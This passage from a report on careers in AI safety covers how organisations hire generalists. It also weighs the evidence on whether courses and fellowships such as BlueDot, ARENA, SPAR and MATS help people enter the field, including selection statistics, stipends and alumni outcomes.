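Some employers told MATS Research that three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. They also wanted mentors to fill in a standard evaluation covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. MATS, which runs a fellowship, benefits if employers value mentors' references, but other evidence also shows that employers rely heavily on people they know.

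Ben West, who hires generalists, explained why in a discussion of Marais (2026), in *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, a freelance web designer's account of trying to enter the field. West wanted a way to advertise for highly skilled people and had found a problem with every wording:

- Putting "senior" in the job title discourages talented young people.
- Asking for people who *have done* a certain task excludes anyone who hasn't held a very similar job.
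- Asking for people who *could do* it mostly selects for self-confidence, and so does asking for a "highly skilled generalist".

If West instead asks trusted contacts for names, they apply the standard roughly as he would. He acknowledged that this means not hiring outside his own circle.

### Interviews with applicants and employers

The most detailed source on hiring for jobs outside research is a two-part interview study from 2026 by two professionals who were trying to move into the field themselves. For the first part, they contacted about 20 organisations, which led to seven interviews (including a follow-up with an earlier interviewee) and one written reply. Most of these responses came from organisations that work on fieldbuilding or governance, so technical research groups were poorly represented.

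The second part added 25 interviews, 18 with applicants and seven with people involved in hiring. The applicants had worked for an average of 15 years in areas such as technology, law, government and health care.

The way the researchers recruited these 18 people probably made the results gloomier. Most came through the outreach that followed the first article, which argued that outsiders had no reliable way in and asked readers what had made their move harder than it needed to be. Someone whose applications had gone unanswered for six months had more reason to reply than someone hired after two interviews, who may never have seen the article or may have had nothing to complain about. The researchers did invite success stories, but they didn't separate people who had found work from people still looking. They also acknowledged starting with the idea that generalists needed a new fellowship.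 The interviews are therefore good evidence that applicants have these experiences, but they don't show how often.

The most consistent finding of the first part was that employers hire through personal connections. Four contributors said this was the most common way of hiring, and all but one of the others implied it. For example, a departing employee might recommend a successor, or a manager might remember someone from a conference. One small research organisation no longer counted operations hiring among its main problems because a referral had just solved it.

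When organisations advertise, they can get far more applications than they can read properly. One received 670 for a single special-projects post. Employers reportedly spend between 30 seconds and about five minutes on each applicant, so one person would need between about six hours and seven working days to read 670 applications. At 30 seconds each, the reader can do little more than look for familiar names and job titles. Other employers reported that open rounds brought in few applicants.

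AI is partly responsible for the volume of applications. It has made applying so easy that employers can no longer infer much interest from an application, or clear thinking from good prose. Recruiters had also begun to distrust CVs that matched the advert too exactly, and some applicants couldn't discuss the experience on their CVs during a call. This distrust is awkward for honest applicants, since career advisers have long told them to tailor their CVs to the job.

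Employers could also use AI to read applications, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that staff at selective programmes are usually very sceptical of this, except to reject the most obvious mismatches. Anthropic uses Claude to write job descriptions, develop interview questions and find possible candidates, but says it does not let Claude make hiring decisions.

Three organisations in the second part of the study had trouble judging credentials from outside the field, and nine applicants didn't know which credentials mattered. One applicant with ten years of experience in product management was advised to show initiative by building something, but nobody could say what kind of project would count. One reader of the study, who had worked in public health for more than 20 years, mostly in government, had heard from several people that former officials were too rigid and rule-bound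 for AI work. The reader replied that public health workers constantly make decisions on new problems with too little information and money, a skill that many AI safety organisations want.

In eight accounts, people with long careers in operations or communications faced interviewers who were still learning how to assess such work. Some of these interviewers were early in their careers or relied heavily on questions written by AI. In one case, the work test measured different skills from those in the job description. Five interviewees described adverts that combined several unrelated jobs, which happens when a small organisation puts all the work nobody is doing into one post.

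Large companies may find it easier to take on outsiders. Anthropic says in *Shape how AI meets the world* that about half of its technical staff had no previous machine learning experience, though that figure covers the whole company and its safety teams may differ. It also advises engineers to apply as engineers rather than researchers, because they will do better in the interviews.

### Whether commitment or competence comes first

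The employers in the first part disagreed about what to look for. Some put mission alignment first, because they thought a new employee could learn about the field on the job, but an organisation could do little about someone who didn't care about its purpose. Others put professional skill first. They argued that anyone willing to accept the field's salaries and uncertain prospects had already shown commitment by applying, so testing for more would only drive away capable people.

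Employers can rely less than they once could on low pay to screen applicants for their motives. It works for a charity that pays half of what its applicants could earn elsewhere, but not for a frontier AI company or for METR, which pays high salaries. It also works less well when technology companies are laying people off. Where it doesn't work, employers have to find out about motives in some other way.

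Employers can also mistake ignorance of the field for lack of commitment. Five interviewees on the hiring side described questions about values that actually tested familiarity with the community, such as which events a person had attended and whether they used the right vocabulary. Applicants could therefore fail despite caring deeply about AI risk, or pass without caring much because they had learned the vocabulary. In *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)*, gergo (2025), a fieldbuilder who writes under that name, makes the related argument that a lack of "context", meaning familiarity with the field, is the least obvious reason skilled professionals get rejected early.

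Opinions differ on how long it takes to acquire context. Several employers in the study thought a competent senior professional could learn enough within weeks for most generalist jobs. One had hired a senior person with no AI safety background to deal with outside institutions. That person learned what was needed within weeks and made the organisation much more efficient. For research management roles, one contributor thought a good project manager without research context would struggle, but another disagreed.

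A former head of a small regional AI safety group doubted that weeks would be enough without extensive individual mentoring. In his view, people can reduce the field's competing worldviews to a few bullet points and wrongly believe they understand them. He accepted that an organisation could hire an accountant who would only ever be an accountant. But an employee who doesn't understand the strategy can't safely be promoted, and may later take a job at another organisation that requires that understanding.

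Much of this disagreement goes away once the job is specified. A grantmaker who misunderstands the field can send millions of dollars to a useless project, but a payroll manager who misunderstands it will still pay people on time. A commenter on Marais's article, who works in communications, made a similar point about commitment. Programmes that train researchers worry that their graduates will make AI more powerful at a company such as xAI, but a web designer or personnel manager is much less likely to do that. The commenter did accept that committed people are less likely to leave for a better-paid job.

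Applicants often hear that they should demonstrate commitment by writing in public. Marais had heard this repeatedly, and had spent six months following various advice, including redesigning web pages for two AI safety organisations as a volunteer. She doubted that public writing was a good use of most people's time. West agreed, and thought applicants should instead "clearly demonstrate success" in the work they want to be hired for. A web designer can do this with finished websites. Success in recruiting is harder to demonstrate, and West thought that writing about recruiting might be one of the better ways to do it.

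One person who hires for METR made roughly this offer: anyone who scored well on a benchmark that METR gives to AI models would get an interview, with the flight paid. For operations jobs, the employers in the interview study came close to agreeing that a work test was the best evidence, whatever they thought about alignment. A good test lets employers judge the work without settling the argument about values. But it can't show whether someone will stay, and no organisation has published a comparison of how its most committed and most skilled recruits turned out.

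### What careful selection costs

The interview study includes a rough estimate of the time applicants spend on one vacancy. If 500 people each spend 4 hours, they spend 2,000 hours in total, and only the successful applicant's 4 hours lead to a job. Even if AI wrote 90% of the applications with almost no human effort, the 50 remaining serious applicants would still spend 200 hours, or five full working weeks.

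The 4-hour figure is an assumption, and a process with several stages would spread the time less evenly. If all 500 people filled in a one-hour form and 50 of them went on to a three-hour test, the total would be 650 hours. Some of that time is useful to applicants, who learn from a good work test and can reuse what they wrote. But five interviewees said that employers underestimate how long their applications take, and one described forms that supposedly took half an hour but contained several essay questions.

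Applicants who get further can spend much more time. One senior professional went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with leaders and a work trial. The applicant would have expected less for a more senior job in another industry. Another applicant completed weeks of tests and then met a final interviewer who hadn't read the earlier work.

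One organisation found that people with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obviously suitable background did very well, setting sensible priorities and showing independent judgement. This is a good reason to use trials. But if strong CVs predict so little, employers who choose people for trials by reading each CV for 30 seconds probably reject some of those who would have done best.

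Small organisations also have less room for hiring mistakes. In an organisation of ten, one bad hire is a tenth of the staff and may take up most of a manager's week. Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, asked why organisations that call their work urgent, and have the money, don't create more jobs for all the strong candidates. Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, replied that applicants with excellent credentials often lack the skills and context a job needs, and that integrating new staff is very difficult. Nick answered that many technology companies expanded quickly during the pandemic and were willing to train imperfect candidates. Another commenter, responding to a comparison with Google, pointed out that a company with nearly 50,000 employees can take more risks on each new hire.

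Some employers say they would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. A reader of the interview study who had worked in regulated finance thought this was backwards, writing that employers there largely accept bad hires as a normal part of business and see an unfilled post as the bigger risk.

Whether to hire now or keep searching depends partly on how much time the new employee will have to do useful work. Suppose that the best applicant available today has a 60% chance of working out, and that searching for six more months would raise this to 75%. Measure the benefit in months of a good employee's work, and let C be the damage done by a bad hire, in the same units. Over the next two years, hiring now is worth 0.6 × 24 − 0.4C = 14.4 − 0.4C, and waiting is worth 0.75 × 18 − 0.25C = 13.5 − 0.25C. Waiting is better only if C is more than 6 months.

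If only the next year matters, the values become 7.2 − 0.4C and 4.5 − 0.25C, and waiting is better only if C is more than 18 months. These numbers are invented, but the direction holds generally. People who expect AI to become extremely dangerous within a year or two have less reason than most employers to wait for a better candidate, which is roughly the argument made in the interview study.

A longer search may not improve the odds of a good hire by much, either. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that even the best assessments of candidates correlate only moderately with later job performance. Two commenters under Nick's article therefore favoured smaller applicant pools, and one suggested closing a vacancy after, say, the first 70 applications. They thought the best applicant in a small pool would hardly be worse than the best in a large one.

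The first 70 applications will probably include a suitable person if suitable people are fairly common. If 20 out of 500 applicants could do the job and they apply in random order, there is about a 95% chance that the first 70 include at least one of them. If only 3 could do it, that chance falls to about 36%. The evidence conflicts on which case is typical. One manager in the study routinely saw at least 20 people per round who looked qualified to go further, whereas others in the field say that almost nobody who applies for generalist posts is suitable.

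Giving feedback would be easier for employers than most other changes, but applicants seldom get any. Anthropic gives none on CVs or interviews, and asks rejected candidates to wait 12 months before reapplying unless their experience has changed significantly. Seven interviewees in the study saw better feedback as one of the field's biggest opportunities, because without it people can't tell whether they lacked a skill, described their experience badly or applied at the wrong time.

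gergo (2026), in *Giving scalable feedback to job applicants (BC #16)*, offers a cheap alternative, a single email to everyone rejected early in the search for a director of the fieldbuilding organisation ENAIS. The email listed what the strongest candidates tended to have, including a record of fieldbuilding aimed at catastrophic risk, a course from an organisation such as BlueDot, and attendance at several effective altruism conferences. gergo admitted that the importance of these conferences was not ideal for the field, but thought they were still the best place to meet people in it. Some of the rejected candidates had more impressive careers than gergo's own, but had never done fieldbuilding in AI safety.

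## Short courses, bootcamps and career advice

A BlueDot course is the quickest item on gergo's list to get. An engineer can take one in the evenings without telling their employer. Other preparation takes longer, such as a three-month part-time research project or five weeks of full-time study in London.

### BlueDot's courses

Most people begin with BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, a 25-hour course on where AI is heading and what anyone could do about it. It runs over five days or five weeks. Each day or week, participants spend three hours reading and writing and two hours on a video call, where about eight of them discuss the material with a facilitator who knows the field. BlueDot tells applicants that it cares only about what they will do next, not about their CVs. The course is free, and those who complete it get a certificate to share with employers.

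Engineers and researchers can go on to BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, which has the same format and takes 30 hours. It covers how to train models to behave well, examine how they work inside, test them for dangerous abilities and control models that may not be trustworthy. Applicants need only a rough idea of how language models learn, and BlueDot considers its own two-hour introduction enough. After the course, participants with coding experience can apply for a "Project Sprint", in which they produce a small piece of work with an expert's help.

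One software engineer wrote in *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course* that the course had "filled in a lot of gaps" and provided a working overview of areas such as threat models and evaluation methods. The engineer mainly gained context, which is what BlueDot's staff think they teach best. Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, reviewed an older and longer course that ended with a 20-hour project. Jones thought participants had learned about the field very well, but that the course did only an "okay" job of teaching skills. Most participants' research taste had gone from poor to okay. Jones wrote that hiring managers often said newcomers lacked research taste, critical thinking and clear writing.

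By the eighth session of that course, attendance had fallen to 67%. Half of the participants submitted a project, and the judges rated 56% of those projects as high quality, so 28% of all participants produced a high-quality project. The current courses are shorter and leave the project to the separate sprint. That probably makes them easier to finish alongside a job, but participants come away with less to show an employer.

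### How many BlueDot participants found work in the field

BlueDot advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months". Evaluation specialist Thomas-Walters audited 17 programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026) and pointed out that BlueDot doesn't define an impactful role, say how many graduates it counted or describe its method.

The figure is also hard to reconcile with BlueDot's other numbers. BlueDot Impact's *About us* says it has trained more than 10,000 people. A quarter of 10,000 would be 2,500, possibly as many as the whole field employs. But BlueDot also says that "100s" of the people it has trained now work on making AI go well. Both statements could be true if only a minority of those trained count as graduates, or if many of the impactful roles are in other fields, such as biosecurity.

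BlueDot gave much more detail about an early version of its alignment course, run in 2022. The organisers received 450 applications and offered 342 people a place. Judging by the applications, 18 of the 342 (5%) already worked on AI safety. In early 2024 BlueDot searched for all 342 online and sent them a survey. It concluded that 123 (36%) were by then working roughly full-time on AI safety, 105 more than when they applied.

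Of those 105 newcomers, 85 had already said in their applications that they wanted to enter the field. The other 20 had shown no such interest, and BlueDot believes that most of them would not be in AI safety without the course. The course cost £440 a student, or about £150,000 in total. That is roughly £1,400 for each of the 105 newcomers, or £7,500 for each of the 20 whose careers the course most plausibly changed.

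The course's real effect could be larger or smaller than 20 people. Some of the 85 might have given up without it, while some of the 20 might have become interested anyway after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. BlueDot also kept poor attendance records in 2022, so the 123 may include people who hardly took part. According to Thomas-Walters, Jamie Bernardi, who helped run the course, later wrote that people take it because they are already interested, "so you'll never know the counterfactual".

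### ARENA's five weeks in London

The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) teaches the hands-on machine learning that BlueDot's courses mostly leave out. Participants work full-time in a London office shared with AI safety researchers, and ARENA arranges their food and accommodation. On a typical day they attend a morning lecture and then write code in pairs, with teaching assistants on call. The first week is optional.

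- **Fundamentals.** Participants learn PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, and work through how a network adjusts itself to reduce its errors.
- **Transformers and interpretability.** They build a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, and then look inside trained models. One exercise is to find "induction heads", components that notice a repeated sequence and predict how it will continue.
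- **Reinforcement learning.** They program agents that learn by trial and error, then use the same methods to train a language model on human preferences.
- **Evaluations.** They decide which danger to test for, generate test questions with a language model and build an AI agent to test. They use Inspect, a software library from Britain's AI Security Institute.
- **Projects.** They carry out a short project of their own, hear from employers and plan their next steps.

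ARENA does not consider itself an entry-level programme. It selects applicants for their programming ability, especially in Python, and for how likely they are to use their new skills on safety rather than on general AI development. Applications for the summer 2026 course closed on 8 March. A coding test and interviews followed, and ARENA announced its decisions on 15 April, which gave successful applicants about six weeks to arrange leave before the start on 25 May.

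ARENA picked 35 people, though elsewhere it reports making 30 offers. Eight could not come, and 26 of the 27 who started completed the course. The table compares them with the previous group, which ARENA taught at the start of the year.

| | January–February 2026 | May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | About 370 | 571 |
| Participants who finished | 29 | 26 |
| With at least about a year as a professional software engineer | 7 | 4 |
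| Average enjoyment, out of 10 | 9.7 | 8.8 |
| In a hiring process at the end | 4 | 6 |
| In a hiring process that came about through ARENA | 1 | 2 |

Places seem to be going increasingly to academics and people already in the field rather than to people from industry. Twelve members of the summer group had a doctorate or were working towards one, and eight already worked in AI safety or had come from a fellowship. Only one was working as a software engineer when they joined.

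On the last day of ARENA's summer course, six participants had a full-time job in AI safety lined up, but all six had received their offers before the course began, so the jobs can't be attributed to it. The most direct evidence of an effect on jobs is two hiring processes that began through ARENA, and their outcomes were not yet known. A survey on the last day is too early to capture most of the jobs a course might lead to. Earlier participants have gone on to fellowships and to engineering jobs at METR, the AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, but ARENA doesn't say how many went to each.

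The evidence on learning comes from participants' self-ratings. On a ten-point scale, their average rating rose from 3.0 to 6.0 for reinforcement learning and from 3.7 to 7.3 for evaluations. They also estimated that learning the four weeks of taught material on their own would have taken 9.6 weeks, including 3.3 for reinforcement learning but only 1.3 for evaluations. An engineer who can't leave work for a month could therefore start with ARENA's evaluation exercises at home, though it may be hard to keep going. One participant thought the main benefit of the course was "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen", rather than speed.

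TARA's *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* describes a 14-week part-time technical course, an option for people who need structure but can't travel. Its organisers designed the course for people who can't pause their careers or leave their families for months.

### Mentored research beside a job

The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) pairs newcomers with experienced mentors for part-time, remote research projects that last three months. The spring 2026 round offered more than 130 projects in AI safety, governance, security and biosecurity. SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* lets participants commit between 5 and 20 hours a week. At the end they present their work at a "Demo Day", which AI safety organisations attend.

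Competition for places has grown quickly. Kairos (2026), which runs SPAR, reported 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people. If each application came from a different person, about one in twelve would get in. Many of the additional applications were weak, so the odds for a strong applicant have fallen less than one would expect from the totals.

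Kairos also found about 80 former participants who now work full-time at core AI safety organisations. An AI agent searched for participants' current jobs, and staff checked each result. Kairos considers the count conservative. But it covers all of Kairos's programmes, including support for student groups, and Kairos doesn't say how many people took part, so we can't calculate a success rate.

Kairos now thinks its most promising participants start doing useful work within about five to nine months, rather than the one to three years it had previously assumed. For SPAR, "most promising" means roughly the top tenth, so a typical participant can't count on moving that quickly.

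AI Safety Camp, which began in 2018, has much less money than Kairos but has published better evidence. It was the only programme in Thomas-Walters's audit to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full, including the least favourable estimate. The assessors warned that the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety, so participants who seem to have switched careers because of the camp might have done so without it.

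### Career advice and short residential events

80,000 Hours offers free one-to-one advice, separately from its headhunting for employers. Successif, another non-profit, specialises in advising mid-career professionals. A good adviser can tell experienced people which jobs are realistic and whom to talk to, and can sometimes change their plans altogether. One commenter on Thomas-Walters's audit noticed that many newcomers aim for technical research by default, although their experience would suit them for more senior work in operations or governance. Redirecting such people may do a lot of good without changing how many people enter the field.

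The effect of an hour of career advice is even harder to measure than that of a course. People who get advice are often also taking courses and going to conferences. If one of them finds a job, the adviser and the organisers of the course and the conference can each count that person as a success, so adding up their totals would overstate how many people they had brought into the field.

Thomas-Walters quotes a statement by 80,000 Hours that in 15 of its headhunting placements, the employers hired people they "weren't otherwise exploring". This is useful evidence on whether employers would have found these people without headhunting, but it doesn't show whether career advice works.

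Some organisations now bring people together for just a few days. Kairos expected to hold six workshops of about 30 people each between June and November 2026. It considers them the best way it knows to get people already familiar with AI safety to switch to full-time work, and it plans a version for mid-career professionals. BlueDot Impact's *Context Week* was a four-day experiment in Berkeley where 24 people debated strategies for dealing with advanced AI and wrote memos about their own career options. An employed person would need a few days of holiday to attend either.

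### Preparing while employed

Cameron Holmes spent more than ten years building software in the finance sector, eventually leading a team of product managers. He had two young daughters, so he did much of his preparation in the evenings. He took BlueDot's alignment course and completed a technical project for it, got advice from 80,000 Hours, and went to meetups in London and a large effective altruism conference. He also made ten applications and got no interviews.

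In January 2025, after 18 months of this, Holmes became a research manager at MATS, where he helps new researchers plan their work and develop their careers. He took a substantial pay cut. His family had worked out the minimum income they could live on, and he had ruled out short-term and grant-funded posts as too insecure.

The course gave him context, but his old job may have mattered as much. Shortly before leaving, he had helped run an internship programme, which is close to what he does now. Someone with the same certificate but no experience of managing people would probably have been a much weaker candidate.

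Another person on a BlueDot course found it too hard to fit study around work and other commitments, and took a few months off work. A consultant with more than 14 years' experience, who also took a career break, spent about 40% of it on applications and work tests, and about 20% each on networking, study and unpaid consulting. On that pattern, a career changer who plans only for the hours of a course would need about five times as long.

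BlueDot Impact publicises some of its success stories. In its podcast episode *Quitting FinTech for AI Safety*, Milos Borenovic explains how he stepped down as a chief executive and entered the field through BlueDot's courses. He is now chief product officer at Lucid Computing, which works on the hardware that runs AI models. Such accounts show that the move is possible, but people who took the same courses and didn't find work in the field seldom appear on podcasts.

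### What a course teaches and what it tells an employer

A course can help an applicant by teaching something the job requires, or by persuading an employer that the applicant was already good, even if they learned nothing from it.

BlueDot's certificate is weak evidence of ability, because BlueDot doesn't select people on their CVs and a discussion group doesn't test them as an exam would. It does show that someone cared enough to spend 25 hours on the subject. The knowledge is probably more useful than the certificate, since applicants who can discuss the field's priorities are less likely to fail the questions many employers ask about motives.

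Getting into ARENA is stronger evidence of ability, because only about 6% of applicants receive an offer after a coding test and interviews. Two commenters on the audit argued that this sort of selection saves employers work, and one compared it to a degree from a prestigious university or a job at a large technology company. Thomas-Walters agreed that it was a real service, which researchers could measure by asking hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person. By the same logic, an engineer who already works at a company with demanding interviews gains less from ARENA's selection than from its machine learning exercises.

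SPAR can provide a reference from a mentor whom employers may know, which a certificate or coding test cannot. But a participant who works five hours a week gives the mentor less than two full working weeks of effort to judge in total. Some employers doubt that even three months of full-time work shows whether someone can do research independently.

An introductory course can be enough for someone who already has the professional skills for a job in operations, communications or policy, as several of the leaders Barnes surveyed said. The same is probably true of some security and implementation jobs. A course is less likely to be enough for a head of operations or a grantmaker, whose decisions depend on a deeper understanding of the field.

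An ordinary software engineer who wants to become a research engineer would need something like ARENA's exercises and then a project that demonstrates what they learned. None of these options is normally enough for people who want to choose their own research questions. Jones found that research taste improved only a little, and many people use ARENA and SPAR as preparation for a full-time fellowship.

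### Why completion and satisfaction are poor measures

The summer ARENA group enjoyed the course less than the previous group did, yet more of its members were in hiring processes at the end. Their housing was 40 minutes from the office and had no air conditioning during heatwaves. Discomfort like that can lower satisfaction scores without affecting how much people learn. Completion rates can also mislead, because they can rise when organisers shorten a course or admit more determined people, as well as when the course improves.

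Job figures are better, but they also need a comparison. Suppose 100 determined engineers take a course and 40 find work in the field. If 40 would have found work in the field anyway, the course did not change how many entered it, though it may have helped some enter sooner. Thomas-Walters found that none of the 17 programmes, which included BlueDot, ARENA and SPAR, had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. Only two had published the response rate for the survey behind their results.

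Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who narrowly got into a programme with those who narrowly missed out. Their application scores are nearly the same, so a large difference in their later careers would probably be due to the programme. Most of the information is already available, because programmes keep their scores and many people list their jobs on LinkedIn. However, programmes would need consent or another legal basis to use the scores in this way.

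A single small programme can't learn much this way. Suppose half of 35 accepted applicants work in AI safety 18 months later, compared with 30% of 35 who narrowly missed out. The difference is 20 percentage points, but with such small groups the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 42 points, so the programme might have had no effect. Combining ten such rounds would narrow the interval to about 13 to 27 points.

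A commenter who has rated hundreds of applicants for ML4Good, which trains newcomers to AI safety, raised another difficulty. Most of a programme's value may come from its three best participants, and nobody comparable to them gets rejected. When another commenter made a similar point, Thomas-Walters replied that the best participants are also the most likely to succeed without the programme. After the audit appeared, ML4Good published its own impact assessment, which gave its survey response rate and full cost per outcome. The assessment had no comparison group, but ML4Good said it aimed to add one for its next cohort.

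## Research fellowships and where their alumni go

A research fellowship pays someone to do AI safety research full-time for several months under an experienced mentor. Fellows can finish with a substantial piece of research and a reference from someone employers know, neither of which a short course usually provides.

The best documented fellowship is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), which began in late 2021 and is based mainly in Berkeley and London. It had 631 alumni by August 2026. In 2026 it also moved to three rounds a year and added tracks for biosecurity and for people who want to found organisations.

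### How MATS selects fellows

Applications for the winter 2027 round of MATS closed on 6 September 2026. MATS asks applicants for their background, two answers of 200 to 600 words and the names of two referees. Applicants also take a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. Those who want to do empirical research (experiments on AI models) then take one or two standard tests of research taste and technical skill. The coding test alone takes three to five hours.

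Next, applicants choose and rank "streams", each led by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. The mentors read the applications to their own streams, often hold interviews or set work tests, and rank the applicants they want. MATS uses both sets of rankings to make matches, so if a mentor's first choice gets a place in a stream that the applicant prefers, the mentor's second choice can get the offer. Offers go out by mid-November for a start on 19 January, which gives an employed person about two months to resign or arrange leave.

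MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows where people dropped out of the summer 2026 round.

| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached mentor review | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

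The other 63 people whom mentors ranked went on a waiting list. MATS had accepted a third of applicants in summer 2022, the first round with open applications.

A language model did the first screen and also scored the applications that passed it. For empirical research, MATS combined the scores like this:

- Total = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills
- Technical skills = 0.50 × machine learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

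Software engineering made up 10.5% of the total (0.35 × 0.30). MATS also multiplied the research score by 1 if the applicant's experience directly matched the chosen streams, 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area and 0.6 if it was distant.

In an invented example that scores each skill out of 10, an excellent software engineer gets 9 for software engineering, 5 for machine learning, 6 for mathematics, 8 for soft skills and 4 for research in a distant area, for a weighted total of 4.6. A doctoral student with 4 for software engineering, 6 for machine learning, 7 for mathematics, 5 for soft skills and 8 for directly relevant research gets 6.7. Raising the engineer's software score to 10 would add only 0.1. A good AI safety project that gave the engineer directly relevant research experience and raised the research score to 6 would bring the total to 6.4. With these weights, an engineer gains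 far more from doing some research than from practising code.

In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with MATS co-executive director Ryan Kidd, the host similarly concluded that applicants in practice need some tangible research output.

In a review of its selection data, MATS (2026) found that mentors in interpretability gave the most weight to mathematics and research skills. Mentors who work on controlling or overseeing untrustworthy models gave more weight to software engineering and soft skills, so an engineer probably has better chances in their streams. A reference from someone at an AI safety organisation helped applicants more than any other type.

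The same review tested whether the selection process picks the applicants who later do best. Across three rounds, a randomly chosen admitted applicant had a higher coding score than a randomly chosen rejected one 70% to 78% of the time. But coding scores had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings of the fellows. All the information in the applications together explained 8% to 34% of the variation in those ratings, depending on the round.

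One reason is that mentors rate only the people who got in. If everyone admitted can code well, coding ability can't explain much of the difference in their ratings. Even so, MATS concluded that selecting people from their applications is very noisy, and recommended giving the coding test less weight or dropping it.

Because selection is so noisy, one rejection is weak evidence that someone is unsuitable. About a quarter of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Some had probably improved. Others may have learned to write a better application, and people who came close the first time may have been more likely to try again.

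### Twelve weeks of research and a longer extension

The autumn 2026 round of MATS lasted ten weeks, and the winter one lasts twelve. Fellows spend the early weeks working out a project with their mentor. They write a research plan, run the experiments or analysis, and finally present a poster at a symposium. Each fellow also has a research manager, who checks on progress, helps when a project gets stuck and can advise on careers.

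Some mentors give detailed technical direction, while others discuss only the overall approach. Alumni told MATS in 2024 that the least useful mentors were generally those with very little time or little experience of mentoring, so applicants have reason to ask about both. Among these alumni, 82% called their peers the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship.

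MATS advises against applying for people who mainly want a structured curriculum or narrow tasks with definite answers. An engineer used to working from a specification may find open-ended research the hardest adjustment, because a fellow may spend three weeks on a question and then have to drop it.

In the autumn round, MATS gave fellows a stipend of $5,000 a month and a computing budget of $8,000 a month for running models. For the winter round, it raised the stipend to $6,400 and the computing budget to as much as $16,000 a month for technical work. It also pays for housing, meals and travel.

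Fellows can then apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month, and more than 80% of applicants get one. The decision depends on the mentor's endorsement and on reviewers who judge the research plan and poster without knowing whose they are. In January 2026, MATS reported that about 75% of fellows continued into the extension, which made up around 60% of fellows' total time in the programme.

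The extension used to be harder to get. In spring 2024, 50 fellows applied and MATS accepted 36. Those accepted generally had to find their own funding from a grantmaker. Fellows in that group said they had only just built up momentum by the end of the main programme, and many produced their first finished work during the extension. A career changer who takes three months' unpaid leave may therefore have to go back to work just as the research becomes useful. Someone who takes the extension will be away from work for roughly nine to fifteen months in total.

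### How other fellowships compare

Anthropic, OpenAI and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley that hosts many AI safety groups, run similar fellowships. More than 200 people have taken part in the four-month Anthropic Fellows Program since early 2025. Anthropic selects fellows through references, technical tests, interviews and a discussion of research. Fellows mostly use openly available models and public interfaces, and they don't have the access to unreleased models that safety staff have.

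Constellation's Astra Fellowship is a five-month, in-person programme in Berkeley. OpenAI says the current round of its Safety Fellowship runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Its fellows can work at Constellation or remotely, and OpenAI expects each of them to produce something substantial, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset.

| Programme | Length | Pay | Computing budget | What applicants need |
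|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks, plus optional extension | $6,400 a month, housing and meals | Up to $16,000 a month | Strong reasoning and research potential; machine learning experience optional |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $3,850 a week | About $15,000 a month | Fluent Python, a strong technical background, and the right to work in the US, UK or Canada |
| Astra | 5 months | $8,400 a month | About $15,000 a month for empirical research | Relevant technical or other expertise; AI safety experience optional |
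| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Nearly 5 months | Monthly stipend | Included | Interest in safety questions about present and future systems |

Anthropic pays its fellows about $16,700 a month, or 2.6 times the MATS stipend before housing and meals. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) puts the total at a little more than $65,000. Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for fellows, but MATS and Constellation help with them.

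Anthropic and Constellation don't give acceptance rates on their programme pages. MATS says it normally selects 4% to 7% of applicants, so even strong candidates would be wise to apply to several programmes.

The Anthropic programme is also a route into Anthropic, though the company guarantees nobody a job. Anthropic says over 35% of past fellows later joined it to work full-time on AI safety, and that it helped many others do the same elsewhere. According to an earlier advert, over 40% had received a full-time offer, and Rumage reported a range of 25% to 50% across rounds. These figures are compatible, since some people turn offers down and later rounds may have differed from earlier ones.

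Constellation says over 80% of Astra's first group now work full-time in AI safety, at organisations including METR, Redwood Research (which studies how to control untrustworthy AI models) and the British and American government AI institutes. Constellation doesn't say how many people were in that group.

### What alumni do afterwards

MATS has published more about its alumni than the other programmes have. In early to mid-2024, it surveyed everyone from its first four rounds, which ended in summer 2023, and 72 people (46%) replied. Of those, 78% were working on alignment: 49% in a job or internship and 29% as independent researchers. One person was working on making AI more capable.

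For someone leaving a secure job, the 49% may matter more than the 78%, because an independent researcher works in the field but may be living on a short grant. One respondent, who had spent years applying for AI safety jobs, wrote that working on short-term grants was "too stressful for me now that I've tried it".

Of the alumni surveyed, 46% replied, and 78% of those who replied worked in the field. If none of the 54% who didn't reply worked in the field, the share among all alumni would be 0.46 × 0.78 = 36%. If all of them did, it would be 36% + 54% = 90%. The survey therefore shows that between about 36% and 90% of these alumni worked in the field.

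Both limits are unrealistic. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to be in the field, the overall share would be 57%. People who have left a field are probably less likely to answer a survey from one of its programmes, so the true share was probably below 78%, but the survey can't show how far below.

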